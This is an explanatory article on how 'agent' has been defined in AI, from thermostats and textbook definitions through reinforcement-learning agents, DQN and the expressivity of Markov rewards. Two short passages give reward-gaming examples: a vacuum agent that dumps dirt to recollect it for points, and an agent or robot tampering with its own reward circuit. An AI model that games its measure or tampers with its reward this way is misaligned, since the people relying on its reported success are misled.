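# What Counts as an AI Agent: Definitions from Reinforcement Learning to Language Models

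## What "agent" meant before deep learning

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that affect it. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. Researchers have used it for thermostats, robot vacuums, programs that learn to play video games and, more recently, language models that search the web or edit files for a user. Some reserve it for systems that learn or pursue goals, while others apply it to almost anything with an input and an output.

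The disagreement over what counts as an agent predates deep learning, the training of large neural networks that has dominated AI since the 2010s. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the first indexed use of "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper by Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger. *Intelligent Agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), a survey of the field, reports that mainstream AI researchers gave agents little thought until the mid to late 1980s. By the time of the survey, a consultancy was forecasting an agent industry worth $3.5 billion by 2000. Carl Hewitt had remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed the people who built agents, much as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed everyone else in AI.

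### A thermostat as an agent

The thermostat is the standard example, and Wooldridge works through it in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter. The environment is the room, and a sensor detects either that it is too cold or that the temperature is OK. The thermostat has two actions, turning the heating on when the room is too cold and turning it off when the temperature is OK. Turning the heating on usually warms the room, but not if someone has left the door open. The thermostat therefore influences its environment without controlling it, and the same action can have different effects in situations that look the same.

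Wooldridge writes this arrangement as two functions. Let S be the set of states the environment can be in, seq(S) the set of all sequences of such states, and A the set of actions. The agent is then a function

action: seq(S) → A

so that its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The environment is a function that takes the current state and the chosen action and returns the set of states that might come next. Running the two together produces a history: a state, an action, a new state, another action, and so on, usually without end. A thermostat ignores the past, so a simpler function, from the current state alone to an action, describes it completely. Wooldridge calls an agent of this kind purely reactive.

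An observation normally contains much less information than the environment does. Suppose only two facts matter, whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is Prime Minister. The environment then has four possible states, but the thermostat has only two possible observations (the textbooks call them percepts), because its sensor responds only to temperature. It can't distinguish two states that differ only in who is Prime Minister.

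Autonomy is harder to define. For Wooldridge, an autonomous system acts without the intervention of humans or other systems, and controls both its internal state and its behaviour. A thermostat qualifies because it switches the heating on and off without anyone's approval. MYCIN, an expert system that helped physicians treat blood infections, fits less well because it received its facts from a user and gave its advice back to that user, so it neither sensed nor changed anything directly. Wooldridge uses it to illustrate the difference between expert systems and agents. *Agents Situated in Environments* (2023), part of a textbook by Poole and Mackworth, uses a broader definition. It allows for a "semi-autonomous" agent that relies on a person both to supply its observations and to carry out the task, which describes MYCIN fairly well.

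### Russell and Norvig: agents and rational agents

Most later writers start from the definition in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Russell and Norvig define an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on it through effectors. Effectors are the parts that do things, such as hands, motors or, in a program, the commands it issues.

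The words "can be viewed as" are deliberate. Russell and Norvig intend the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not a strict division of the world into agents and non-agents. They describe a clock as an agent that has no percepts and moves its hands properly whatever happens around it. They also treat a calculator's square-root function as an agent. Its percepts are keystrokes, and the right action is to display a number whose square matches the input to about 15 decimal places. Later, in the third edition's version of *Intelligent Agents*, they write that treating a calculator as an agent "would hardly aid our understanding" of it. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Roli based on the book, still lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots.

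Being an agent in this sense is no great distinction. The stricter notion is the rational agent, and it depends on a performance measure, meaning an outside standard of success, such as how clean a floor is over an eight-hour shift. For every possible sequence of percepts, a rational agent takes the action that should do best on the measure, judging by those percepts and by whatever knowledge its designer built in. As a formula, it picks the action a that maximises

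E[M | p₁, …, pₜ, K, a]

where M is the score on the performance measure, p₁ to pₜ are the percepts so far, K is the built-in knowledge, and E stands for the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability.

Rationality depends on expected success, not actual success. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and a cargo door falls from a passing airliner and flattens him. Crossing was still rational because nothing he had perceived suggested that the door would fall. Crossing without looking would have been irrational because he could have looked first, which would have improved his prospects. By the same reasoning, a thermostat that heats an empty house can still be rational because it has no sensor for people.

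Whether an agent is rational also depends on the performance measure. The third edition describes a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which cleans its square if it is dirty and otherwise moves to the other one. If it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, no other agent can expect to score higher. If it also loses a point for every move, it does badly, because it keeps moving between two clean squares. A poorly chosen measure can even reward useless work. An agent that earns points for the amount of dirt it collects can raise its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and collecting it again.

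Russell and Norvig also give "autonomy" a stronger meaning than Wooldridge does. In a footnote to the 1995 chapter, they acknowledge the word's common meaning, roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", and set it aside. For them, a system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. If a manufacturer somehow knew when a clock's owner would fly to Australia and built in a correction for that day, the clock would show the right time, but the intelligence would belong to the manufacturer. They also hold that an agent has no autonomy if it looks up each action in a table prepared in advance. A thermostat's two rules amount to a table with two rows, so it is autonomous by Wooldridge's standard but not by theirs.

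Second-hand accounts often mix up editions of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, which affects what counts as an agent. In the second edition's opening chapter, an agent is "just something that acts", but computer agents differ from mere programs in that they operate under autonomous control, perceive their environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and are "capable of taking on another's goals". The third edition's *Introduction* changes the last item to "create and pursue goals". Both editions describe a rational agent as one that acts for the best outcome or, under uncertainty, "the best expected outcome". Bent attributes the third edition's list and the phrase about expected outcomes to the 1995 edition, whose rational agent maximises a performance measure. The ideas are close, but the change to the list matters. For example, a household thermostat with a dial does,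 in a modest way, take on another's goal, the temperature somebody has set, but it doesn't create goals of its own.

### Wooldridge and Jennings: a weak and a strong notion

Wooldridge and Jennings took a different approach and sorted the ways in which people were already using the word. Under what they call the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
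- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- proactiveness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not merely respond.

Proactiveness is fairly easy to achieve on its own but harder to combine with reactivity. Wooldridge points out in the later chapter that any ordinary procedure in a programming language is goal-directed in a weak sense, because its author wrote it to produce a particular result. But the procedure works only if nothing important changes while it runs and the result is still worth having at the end. In a changing environment, an agent has to drop a plan that has failed, without reacting so constantly that it never finishes anything. Wooldridge contrasts the manager who persists with a doomed project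 with the one who keeps switching projects, and considers finding the right balance an open problem for designers.

Researchers who used the strong notion, mostly in AI, meant a system that had the four properties and that they also described or built using concepts normally applied to people, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings show how easily such descriptions can be applied with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description fits the switch's behaviour but is of no use to anyone who knows how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description needs beliefs, desires and the like. Most adults would not count a thermostat as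 an agent by this test, but the result depends on how much the observer knows about the mechanism.

Wooldridge and Jennings thought disagreement over the definition of "agent" hardly mattered if people were building useful applications. But they worried that unless somebody discussed the question, "agent" might become a "noise" term, "subject to both abuse and misuse". Critics of today's usage still quote this warning.

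Wooldridge's 1999 chapter defines an agent more broadly, as any computer system that sits in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. Reactivity, proactiveness and social ability are now the marks of an *intelligent* agent. A thermostat has no social ability and takes no initiative, so it falls outside the weak notion of 1995. Under the 1999 definition it is an agent, though not an intelligent one. So is xbiff, a small Unix program that watches for incoming email and changes an icon when there are unread messages.

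### Franklin and Graesser: agents and mere programs

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) was the most direct attempt to stop the word "agent" from covering all software. When Franklin and Graesser said they worked on autonomous agents, colleagues tended to reply that these sounded just like computer programs. They collected ten definitions from researchers and companies and found no general agreement. Russell and Norvig's definition was too broad for their purpose because it makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output. Brustoloni's definition required action "in the real world" and so excluded software altogether.

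Franklin and Graesser's own definition requires an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, and to sense it and act on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". The agent's actions must also affect what it senses later. Most ordinary programs don't qualify because they don't run continuously, their actions don't affect what they sense later, or both. A payroll program's output does not normally change what the program reads next, and after one run it "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. A thermostat qualifies because it runs all the time and the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures. Franklin and Graesser accept that thermostats and bacteria count as agents in order to have a definition at all. They also concede that the resulting class is probably too large to be useful without further conditions.

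Their spell-checker example is more instructive because the task stays the same while the classification changes. A spell-checker attached to a word processor is typically not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes as they occur "might well be an agent".

The table below applies each definition to the thermostat and the spell-checker. Franklin and Graesser judged both devices under their own definition, and Wooldridge judged the thermostat under his. The other verdicts are based on the wording of the definitions, and some are debatable.

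| Definition | Thermostat | Spell-checker run on a finished text | Spell-checker that corrects during typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russell and Norvig, rational agent | Yes, if the measure is a warm room | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
| *Introduction*, third-edition list | No: it creates no goals | No | No |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | No: no initiative, no social ability | No: it waits for a command | Doubtful: some initiative, little communication |
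| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | No | No | No |
| Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Typically not | Possibly |
| Wooldridge, 1999 | Yes, but not an intelligent one | Doubtful: it works like a compiler | Probably, like xbiff |

### Learning, goals and who supplies them

Much of the disagreement comes down to three questions, one of which is whether an agent must learn. In the third edition, a rational agent should learn what it can, to make up for gaps and errors in its designer's knowledge. The book's example of failing to learn is the dung beetle, which carries on as if plugging its nest even after someone has taken away its ball of dung. Franklin and Graesser treat learning as an optional property that defines a subclass of agents. Wooldridge considers it essential in some applications and undesirable in others, presumably because the operator of a safety-critical system wants it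 to keep behaving as it did in testing.

Definitions differ on whether an agent must have a goal. For Russell and Norvig, the goal is the measure by which others will judge the design, and the agent need not represent it. The square-root function computes square roots well without representing that goal. Franklin and Graesser, by contrast, include an agenda in their definition, and Wooldridge and Jennings require goal-directed behaviour even under their weak notion of agency. Poole and Mackworth's textbook is the most permissive. Its section *Agents* counts the wind and gravity as agents because they act in an environment. It then distinguishes "purposive" agents, which have preferences, and leaves the modeller to decide whether a dog is one of them.

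An agent's goal has to come from somebody or something. In the 1995 textbook, "some authority" imposes the performance measure. Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda" includes both the drives that evolution gave animals and the goals that a designer put into a program, so it implies less independence than the phrase suggests. They noticed that "agent" can mean someone who acts or someone who acts in another's place with permission, and they chose to define only the first. IBM's definition, which they quote, had software working "on behalf of a user or another program". That is closer to the usage of law and economics, where, as Benthall and Clark (2025) note in *Validity Is What You Need*, an agent serves the purposes of somebody else, the principal. Even the thermostat serves the purposes of two people, the designer who chose the rule that connects cold to heating and whoever sets the temperature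 on the dial.

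## The reinforcement-learning agent: a learner that maximises reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent is a system that learns by trial and error to choose actions that get as much reward as possible over time. Reward is a number that arrives after each action. It serves much the same purpose as Russell and Norvig's performance measure, except that the agent itself receives it and learns from it. An ordinary thermostat is not an agent in this sense because it receives no reward and never changes its rule.

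### One turn of the loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's classic textbook, use the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. An RL agent makes the robot's high-level decisions, and all it observes is whether the battery is high or low. It can send the robot to search for cans, have it wait for someone to bring one or, if the battery is low, send it back to base to recharge. One turn of the loop might go like this:

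1. The agent observes that the battery is low.
2. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, selects "search".
3. The environment responds. If the battery lasts, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each can and observes that the battery is still low. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. The agent then receives a reward of −3 and observes that the battery is high.
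4. The agent updates its policy. After a few rewards of −3, it should become less likely to search on a low battery.

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

- S, the set of states (here, battery high and battery low);
- A, the set of actions;
- P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected reward for taking action a in state s;
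- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This restricts what a designer can use as the state. If old batteries fail more often, for example, the state has to include the battery's age. In many tasks the agent can't observe the whole state. Researchers model these tasks as partially observable MDPs, in which the agent has to rely on its current observations and its memory of earlier ones.

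The policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Learning consists of changing π.

### Return, discounting and value

Recharging the robot earns nothing on that step, but it makes the next search safe. An agent that considered only the next reward would never see the point of it. RL agents therefore aim for the highest expected return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counted for less:

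Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and two paths lead out of a maze, with a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. On the short path, the agent receives the reward on the third step, so the path is worth 0.9² = 0.81 at the start. (The exponent is 2 because the first step's reward is not discounted.) On the long path, the agent receives the reward on the fifth step, so the path is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656. The agent therefore prefers the short path. It would choose the long path only if the reward at the end of it were more than about 1.23.

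With γ = 1, both paths are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter one. A designer could give it a reason by replacing the exit reward with a reward of −1 for every step, which makes the short path worth −3 and the long one −5. With the original reward and γ = 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so both paths are worth 0 at the start. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) interprets the discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction will end at the next step. If γ is 0.95 and each step takes a tenth of a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead.

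The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards if the agent follows policy π:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, π]

On the short path, the value is 1 just before the last step, 0.9 one step earlier and 0.81 at the start. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relationship, the Bellman equation, lets an agent improve its estimate for one state by using its estimate for the next, without waiting for the attempt to end.

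Values are averages over possible outcomes, so the agent chooses by expected success, as Russell and Norvig's rational agent does. If the short path led to the exit only four times in five and otherwise to a dead end, its value would be 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.648. The long path, at 0.656, would then be slightly better.

Many RL methods estimate the value of each action in each state, written Q(s, a), which is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. For an optimal policy, this value is written Q*. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by always taking the action with the highest Q* value in its current state.

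### The Atari agent of 2015

The can-collecting robot's action values all fit in a table with five rows, two for a high battery and three for a low one. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so deep RL uses a neural network instead, which can estimate values even for screens that did not appear in training.

The best-known early example is the deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind published in *Nature* in February 2015. It learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) write in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's own account, that DQN received only the raw pixels, the set of available actions and the game score. The network's architecture and tuning parameters were the same for every game.

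On each turn, the program shrinks the screen image and feeds the last four frames to the network. The network outputs an estimate of Q for each joystick action. The program then takes the action with the highest estimate, except for some random moves during training that let it try alternatives. The game continues, and the change in score becomes the reward.

The program also stores each experience, consisting of the frames, the action, the reward and the frames that followed. To learn, it draws samples from this store and compares the network's estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

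r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The target is the reward the program received plus the discounted value of the best action on the next screen. The program adjusts the network's weights to bring its estimate closer to the target, which amounts to applying the Bellman equation to a network instead of a table. DeepMind called the reuse of stored experience "experience replay", and Kumaran and Hassabis report that performance fell severely without it.

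DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In more than half of the games, it scored above 75% on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional human games tester is 100%. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would knock out bricks from behind.

In this system, "the agent" meant the network, its store of experience and its learning procedure. The game, the screen and the joystick belonged to the environment. The designers had fixed much in advance, including the available actions, the use of the score as reward, the discount factor, the network's architecture, the number of frames and the learning rule. The program learned the network's weights from experience, starting afresh for each game. It learned to dig the tunnel in Breakout this way, in pursuit of the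 points that the designers had chosen as its goal.

### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The agent that directs the can-collecting robot doesn't include the robot's wheels, gripper or even navigation software. Sutton and Barto's rule is that whatever the agent can't change arbitrarily belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors and sensors are usually part of the environment, as are a person's muscles and eyes. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can understand its environment fully and still find its task hard, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

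The same rule puts the reward outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot computes it. The reward defines the task. If the agent could set it at will, it could give itself the maximum and never collect a can. But this boundary is a modelling convention and doesn't physically stop a robot from tampering with the circuit.

Other writers place the reward differently. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function, their counterpart to the total reward, as external to both the agent and the environment because it defines the designer's problem. Murphy opens with a diagram in which the agent computes rewards itself by comparing its internal state with its own goal, but switches to the usual arrangement when defining an MDP. The choice affects whether one describes the agent as having its own goal, as in Murphy's diagram, or as receiving a goal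 from outside as a stream of numbers, as Sutton and Barto do.

The boundary between agent and environment can also move. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, the forces at the tyres, the twitches of individual muscles or the choice of where to go. Sutton and Barto ask readers, as an exercise, whether any of these is the right level. In practice, the designer sets the boundary by choosing the states, actions and rewards for the task.

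*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that this choice has mathematical consequences. In the Atari system, shrinking the image can count as the environment's last step or the agent's first. The program runs identically either way, but Q* will generally differ, because it assigns a number to each state and action, and a full-resolution screen is a different state from a shrunken one.

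One of Jiang's examples has just two situations, A and B, which occur equally often. Only one action is available, and it earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and predicts 0.5 in both. If A and B count as separate states of the environment, the correct values are 1 and 0, so the prediction is wrong in both. If the learner's inability to distinguish them counts as part of the environment, there is a single state with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is exactly right. A standard type of theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least 0.5 under the one-state description, but only −0.5 under the two-state description, which is useless because no reward is below zero.

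The optimal policy can depend on what the agent observes. Suppose a game ends in either A or B, with A at least as likely as B, and the player then presses one of two buttons. The left button wins in A and the right button wins in B. An agent that can see whether it is in A or B can always win, so any earlier behaviour is optimal. To play optimally, an agent that can't see this has to make A as likely as possible during the game and then press the left button. Recordings of the first agent's play could therefore be useless for training the second. At the extreme, if the agent could observe the state of the computer's random-number generator, the optimal policy would be that of a player who knows every chance event in advance.

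The average return of a fixed policy does not depend on where one draws the agent's boundary, because one can measure it by running the policy many times and averaging the results. Whether the policy is optimal, however, may depend on the boundary. Some researchers argue that whether a system is an agent at all also depends on a choice of this kind.

### A standard model of environments but not of agents

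An MDP specifies the task in detail but includes nothing about the agent except the actions open to it. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, call this emphasis the "environment spotlight". They object that RL has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP and its close relatives, but no standard model of an agent. Q-learning, the method DQN is based on, doesn't provide one because it is only one way to build an agent.

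Abel and colleagues argue that this has begun to hold the field back. Researchers struggle even to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which use predictions of how the environment will respond, and "model-free" agents, which don't. Questions about agents that have limited computing power or are physically part of their environment mostly fall outside the field's basic mathematical language.

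A policy is only a partial model of the agent. It gives the probability of every action in every state, which is enough to calculate a return, but it doesn't describe how the agent learns, what it remembers or how much computation it needs. Two agents with the same policy could later behave differently because only one of them is still learning.

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, proposed a general model of an agent's internal parts. He looked for parts that psychology, AI, economics, control theory and neuroscience have in common, and left out anything specific to our world, such as vision, language or three-dimensional space. The resulting agent has four components, which the table compares with DQN.

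| Component | What it does | In DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Condenses past observations and actions into a summary of the current situation | Mostly a fixed step: the last four frames |
| Reactive policy | Quickly maps that summary to an action | Take the action with the highest estimated value |
| Value function | Estimates the total reward to come | The neural network |
| Transition model | Predicts what each possible action would lead to, so that the agent can plan | None |

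DQN therefore lacks one of the four components. This doesn't disqualify it as an agent, because Sutton notes that few agents have all four in fully developed form, and he intends the model as a reference point for describing how a new design differs. He acknowledges that the model omits exploration and curiosity. It describes the parts in general terms, without equations, so it isn't the formal model that Abel and colleagues want, though they cite it and say they are echoing its call.

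Murphy's survey comes closer to a formal model. Its agent has an internal state z, which it updates after each action a and observation o:

zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

SU stands for "state update". The policy uses z to choose the next action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, usually more slowly. These equations cover memory and learning as well as behaviour, but they are general enough to fit almost any design, so they don't specify which parts an agent must have.

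### A policy that has stopped learning

DeepMind measured DQN's scores after training, over 30 episodes of each game with different starting conditions. The network's weights were fixed by then. Whether it was still an agent depends on whether the definition requires an agent to keep learning.

The second complaint in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* concerns this way of working. Abel and colleagues argue that RL researchers tend to treat learning as a search for a solution, which can stop once the agent has found one. The MDP encourages this view because every MDP has at least one fixed policy that no other policy can beat, and an agent that has found it has nothing left to learn. They would rather study agents that go on adapting indefinitely, but they acknowledge that it is unclear how to evaluate an agent when there is no optimal policy to compare it with. (Their third target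 is the reward hypothesis, Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising cumulative reward.)

Sutton gives grounds both for and against counting a fixed network as an agent. He says all four components of the common model "must involve learning", which would exclude it. But the same paper describes a decision maker more loosely, as something that acts with some autonomy, is sensitive to its input and has a purposeful effect on its future input. A fixed DQN playing Breakout fits this description, and it would also meet Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent's actions affect what it senses later.

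In Murphy's equations, the policy's parameters stop changing when training ends, but the internal state z still changes. A fixed policy with memory can therefore adapt within an episode, for example by avoiding a corridor that turned out to be a dead end a minute ago, but it loses that information when its memory is reset.

A fixed policy is therefore still an agent in the broad sense, since it observes and acts, and one can still calculate its expected return. But it is no longer a learner that maximises reward. If engineers cut the reward signal, the network would choose exactly the same actions. If they swapped left and right on the joystick, a DQN that was still learning could eventually recover, but a fixed one would keep missing the ball. Russell and Norvig's test of autonomy gives a mixed result, because the network's behaviour came largely from its own experience but new experience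 cannot change its rule.

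## Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, as Sutton stated it in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. Abel and colleagues count it among RL's dogmas. It implies that a designer can write any goal as a reward, so RL's definition of an agent would leave no goals out. If the hypothesis is false, some goals are out of reach for a reward-maximising agent, however well it learns.

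John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that this definition and the reward hypothesis together imply that solving RL would be enough to build AI.

### The reward hypothesis and "reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a different claim with a similar name. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social intelligence, can be understood as serving to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger must still recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels about the hiding places. The paper's leading artificial example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new opening sequences in Go while receiving a reward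 of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 until the game ended.

"Reward Is Enough" suggests that the choice of reward may hardly matter in a world as complex as ours. An agent that received a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collected might eventually have to understand tides, persuade people to help and set up a pebble-collecting company.

A footnote in *Reward is enough* distinguishes the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can represent, from the paper's own claim, which is about the abilities an agent would develop in pursuing one of those goals. Either could be true without the other. A squirrel might need a good deal of intelligence to find nuts even if no reward could represent fairness. And even if some reward could represent every goal, agents might learn from rewards too slowly to acquire language, since Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about the speed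 of learning.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) turned part of the reward hypothesis into a mathematical question. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob, and can communicate it only by choosing a reward function that Bob will learn to maximise. The question is whether she can always find a reward function that conveys her task.

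The reward has to be Markov, so it can depend only on the latest state, action and next state. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and its discount factor is fixed. The policies are deterministic, so each always takes the same action in a given state.

The answer depends on what a task is. One could define it as reaching a goal, but this leaves out much of what a designer cares about. Russell and Norvig's textbook has a small grid with a goal square and a fire square. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour there, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square. Abel and colleagues therefore considered three richer kinds of task:

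- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice sorts all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses her task if every acceptable policy has the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others, perhaps as great, good and dangerous, and may have no view about the rest. The expected returns have to match her ranking.
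- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks particular sequences of states and actions. For example, she might want Bob to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

They proved that for each kind of task, there are pairs of environment and task for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem in a stronger form, in which *every* finite environment has some set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses. Taken literally, this is false for environments with only one state. There, a policy is just a choice of action, and Alice can express any set of acceptable policies by giving the acceptable actions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

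### The two-state case

The proof needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a greenhouse robot works a morning shift and an evening shift. In each shift it can either water the plants (action 1) or sweep the floor (action 2). Alice wants both jobs done every day, in either order. The robot observes only whether it is morning or evening, and the shifts alternate whatever it does.

There are four deterministic policies. V(12) is the expected return of watering in the morning and sweeping in the evening, V(11) is the expected return of watering in both shifts, and so on. Alice accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22.

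Let m be the discounted number of mornings and e the discounted number of evenings. If the robot starts in the morning and γ is 0.9 per shift, m is about 5.26 and e about 4.74. The robot's actions don't affect either number, so the return of any policy is

V(ij) = m × R(morning, i) + e × R(evening, j)

Adding the returns of the two unacceptable policies gives m times both morning rewards plus e times both evening rewards. Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives the same terms in a different order. Therefore

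V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21)

Suppose Alice has found a reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal, each with return V*. The right-hand side is then 2V*. Neither term on the left can exceed V*, the highest possible return, so both must equal V*. A robot that waters twice a day and never sweeps therefore scores as well as one that does both jobs.

Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can express a task of this form, whatever the discount factor and however the actions affect the transitions. This is because whether an action is optimal in a state of an MDP doesn't depend on what the agent does in other states. If two policies are optimal and each visits every state, any policy that mixes their actions is optimal too. Alice's task depends on a connection between two choices, but a Markov reward can only score each choice separately.

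Alice could drop the requirement that the acceptable policies tie and ask only that they score higher than the rest. This doesn't help in the greenhouse, because V(12) and V(21) can't both be greater than V(11) and V(22) when the sums are equal. It does help with some other tasks. Suppose Alice accepts any policy except sweeping in both shifts. Any reward that makes the three acceptable policies tie also makes the fourth tie with them. But a reward of 1 for watering and 0 for sweeping gives returns of 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0, so all three acceptable policies score higher than the fourth.

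A reward also can't express Alice's preference about what Bob would do in a state he never visits, because his choice there never affects his return. This limitation is less interesting, and it doesn't arise in the greenhouse example because the robot works both shifts.

### Adding memory to the state

Abel and colleagues give a more familiar example, in which a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the robot's position. Suppose the robot can start in any square. If "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" are all optimal, then every move is optimal in every square, so a policy that keeps changing direction is also optimal.

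Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), in a summary with the same title on DeepMind's website, give the example of going all the way round an obstacle in either direction. A reward for this task would have to make both directions optimal in every square of the circuit. A robot that stepped back and forth between two squares forever would then score as well as one that completed the circuit.

A reward can express all of these tasks if the state contains a little more information. On the grid, the state could include the direction of the robot's last move. Alice can then give a reward of 1 for repeating that move and 0 for changing direction. In the greenhouse, the evening state could include which job the robot did in the morning, and Alice can give a reward of 1 for doing the other one.

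This limits what the theorem implies but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem takes the states as given. Some reward can express each of these goals, but a Markov reward can't when the state leaves out something the goal depends on. As with Jiang's examples, the result depends on a modelling choice the designer makes before learning starts.

### What counts as expressing a task

If a task were just a single deterministic policy, Alice could always express it by giving Bob a reward of 1 whenever he took the action the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards ...*, point out that the question of whether a reward can express the task is then rather trivial. Silver and colleagues likewise accept that, in principle, a designer can choose a reward to induce any behaviour.

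Skalse and Abate prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because a robot in a complex environment will almost never find the optimal one. The reward must therefore also correctly rank the imperfect policies the robot might find. This is a good reason to ask for more than the right optimum, but a full ordering is a much harder requirement to meet. A reward can fail to reproduce Alice's full ranking and still lead Bob to do exactly what she wants, so whether a reward is adequate depends partly on how well Bob learns.

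### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that there is none. It first calculates the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, as in the greenhouse formula. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in which the rewards are the unknowns. Linear programming can solve all these inequalities together. When the goal is a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm needs to compare them only with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

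The running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the task description, but the description can be very long. An environment with ten states and four actions has over a million deterministic policies, more than most designers would want to rank. The rewards must also be free to take any value. If they are limited to 0 and 1, for example, deciding whether a reward fits a given ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

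To estimate how often expression fails, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small random environments. They tested 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies, and each set contained two of them. They then varied six things in turn:

- the number of states;
- the number of actions;
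- the discount factor;
- the randomness of the transitions;
- the number of acceptable policies;
- how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

In nearly all cases, no reward could express some of the tasks. The share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. The mixing argument explains why. Two policies that differ in all four states can be mixed in 14 ways, and if every state gets visited, a reward that makes both policies optimal also makes all 14 mixtures optimal. A reward could express more tasks when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and didn't have to tie with each other.

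The experiment shows that failures aren't confined to specially constructed examples, but it doesn't show how often they occur in real tasks. The policies that a designer would accept usually share a purpose, unlike two policies picked at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

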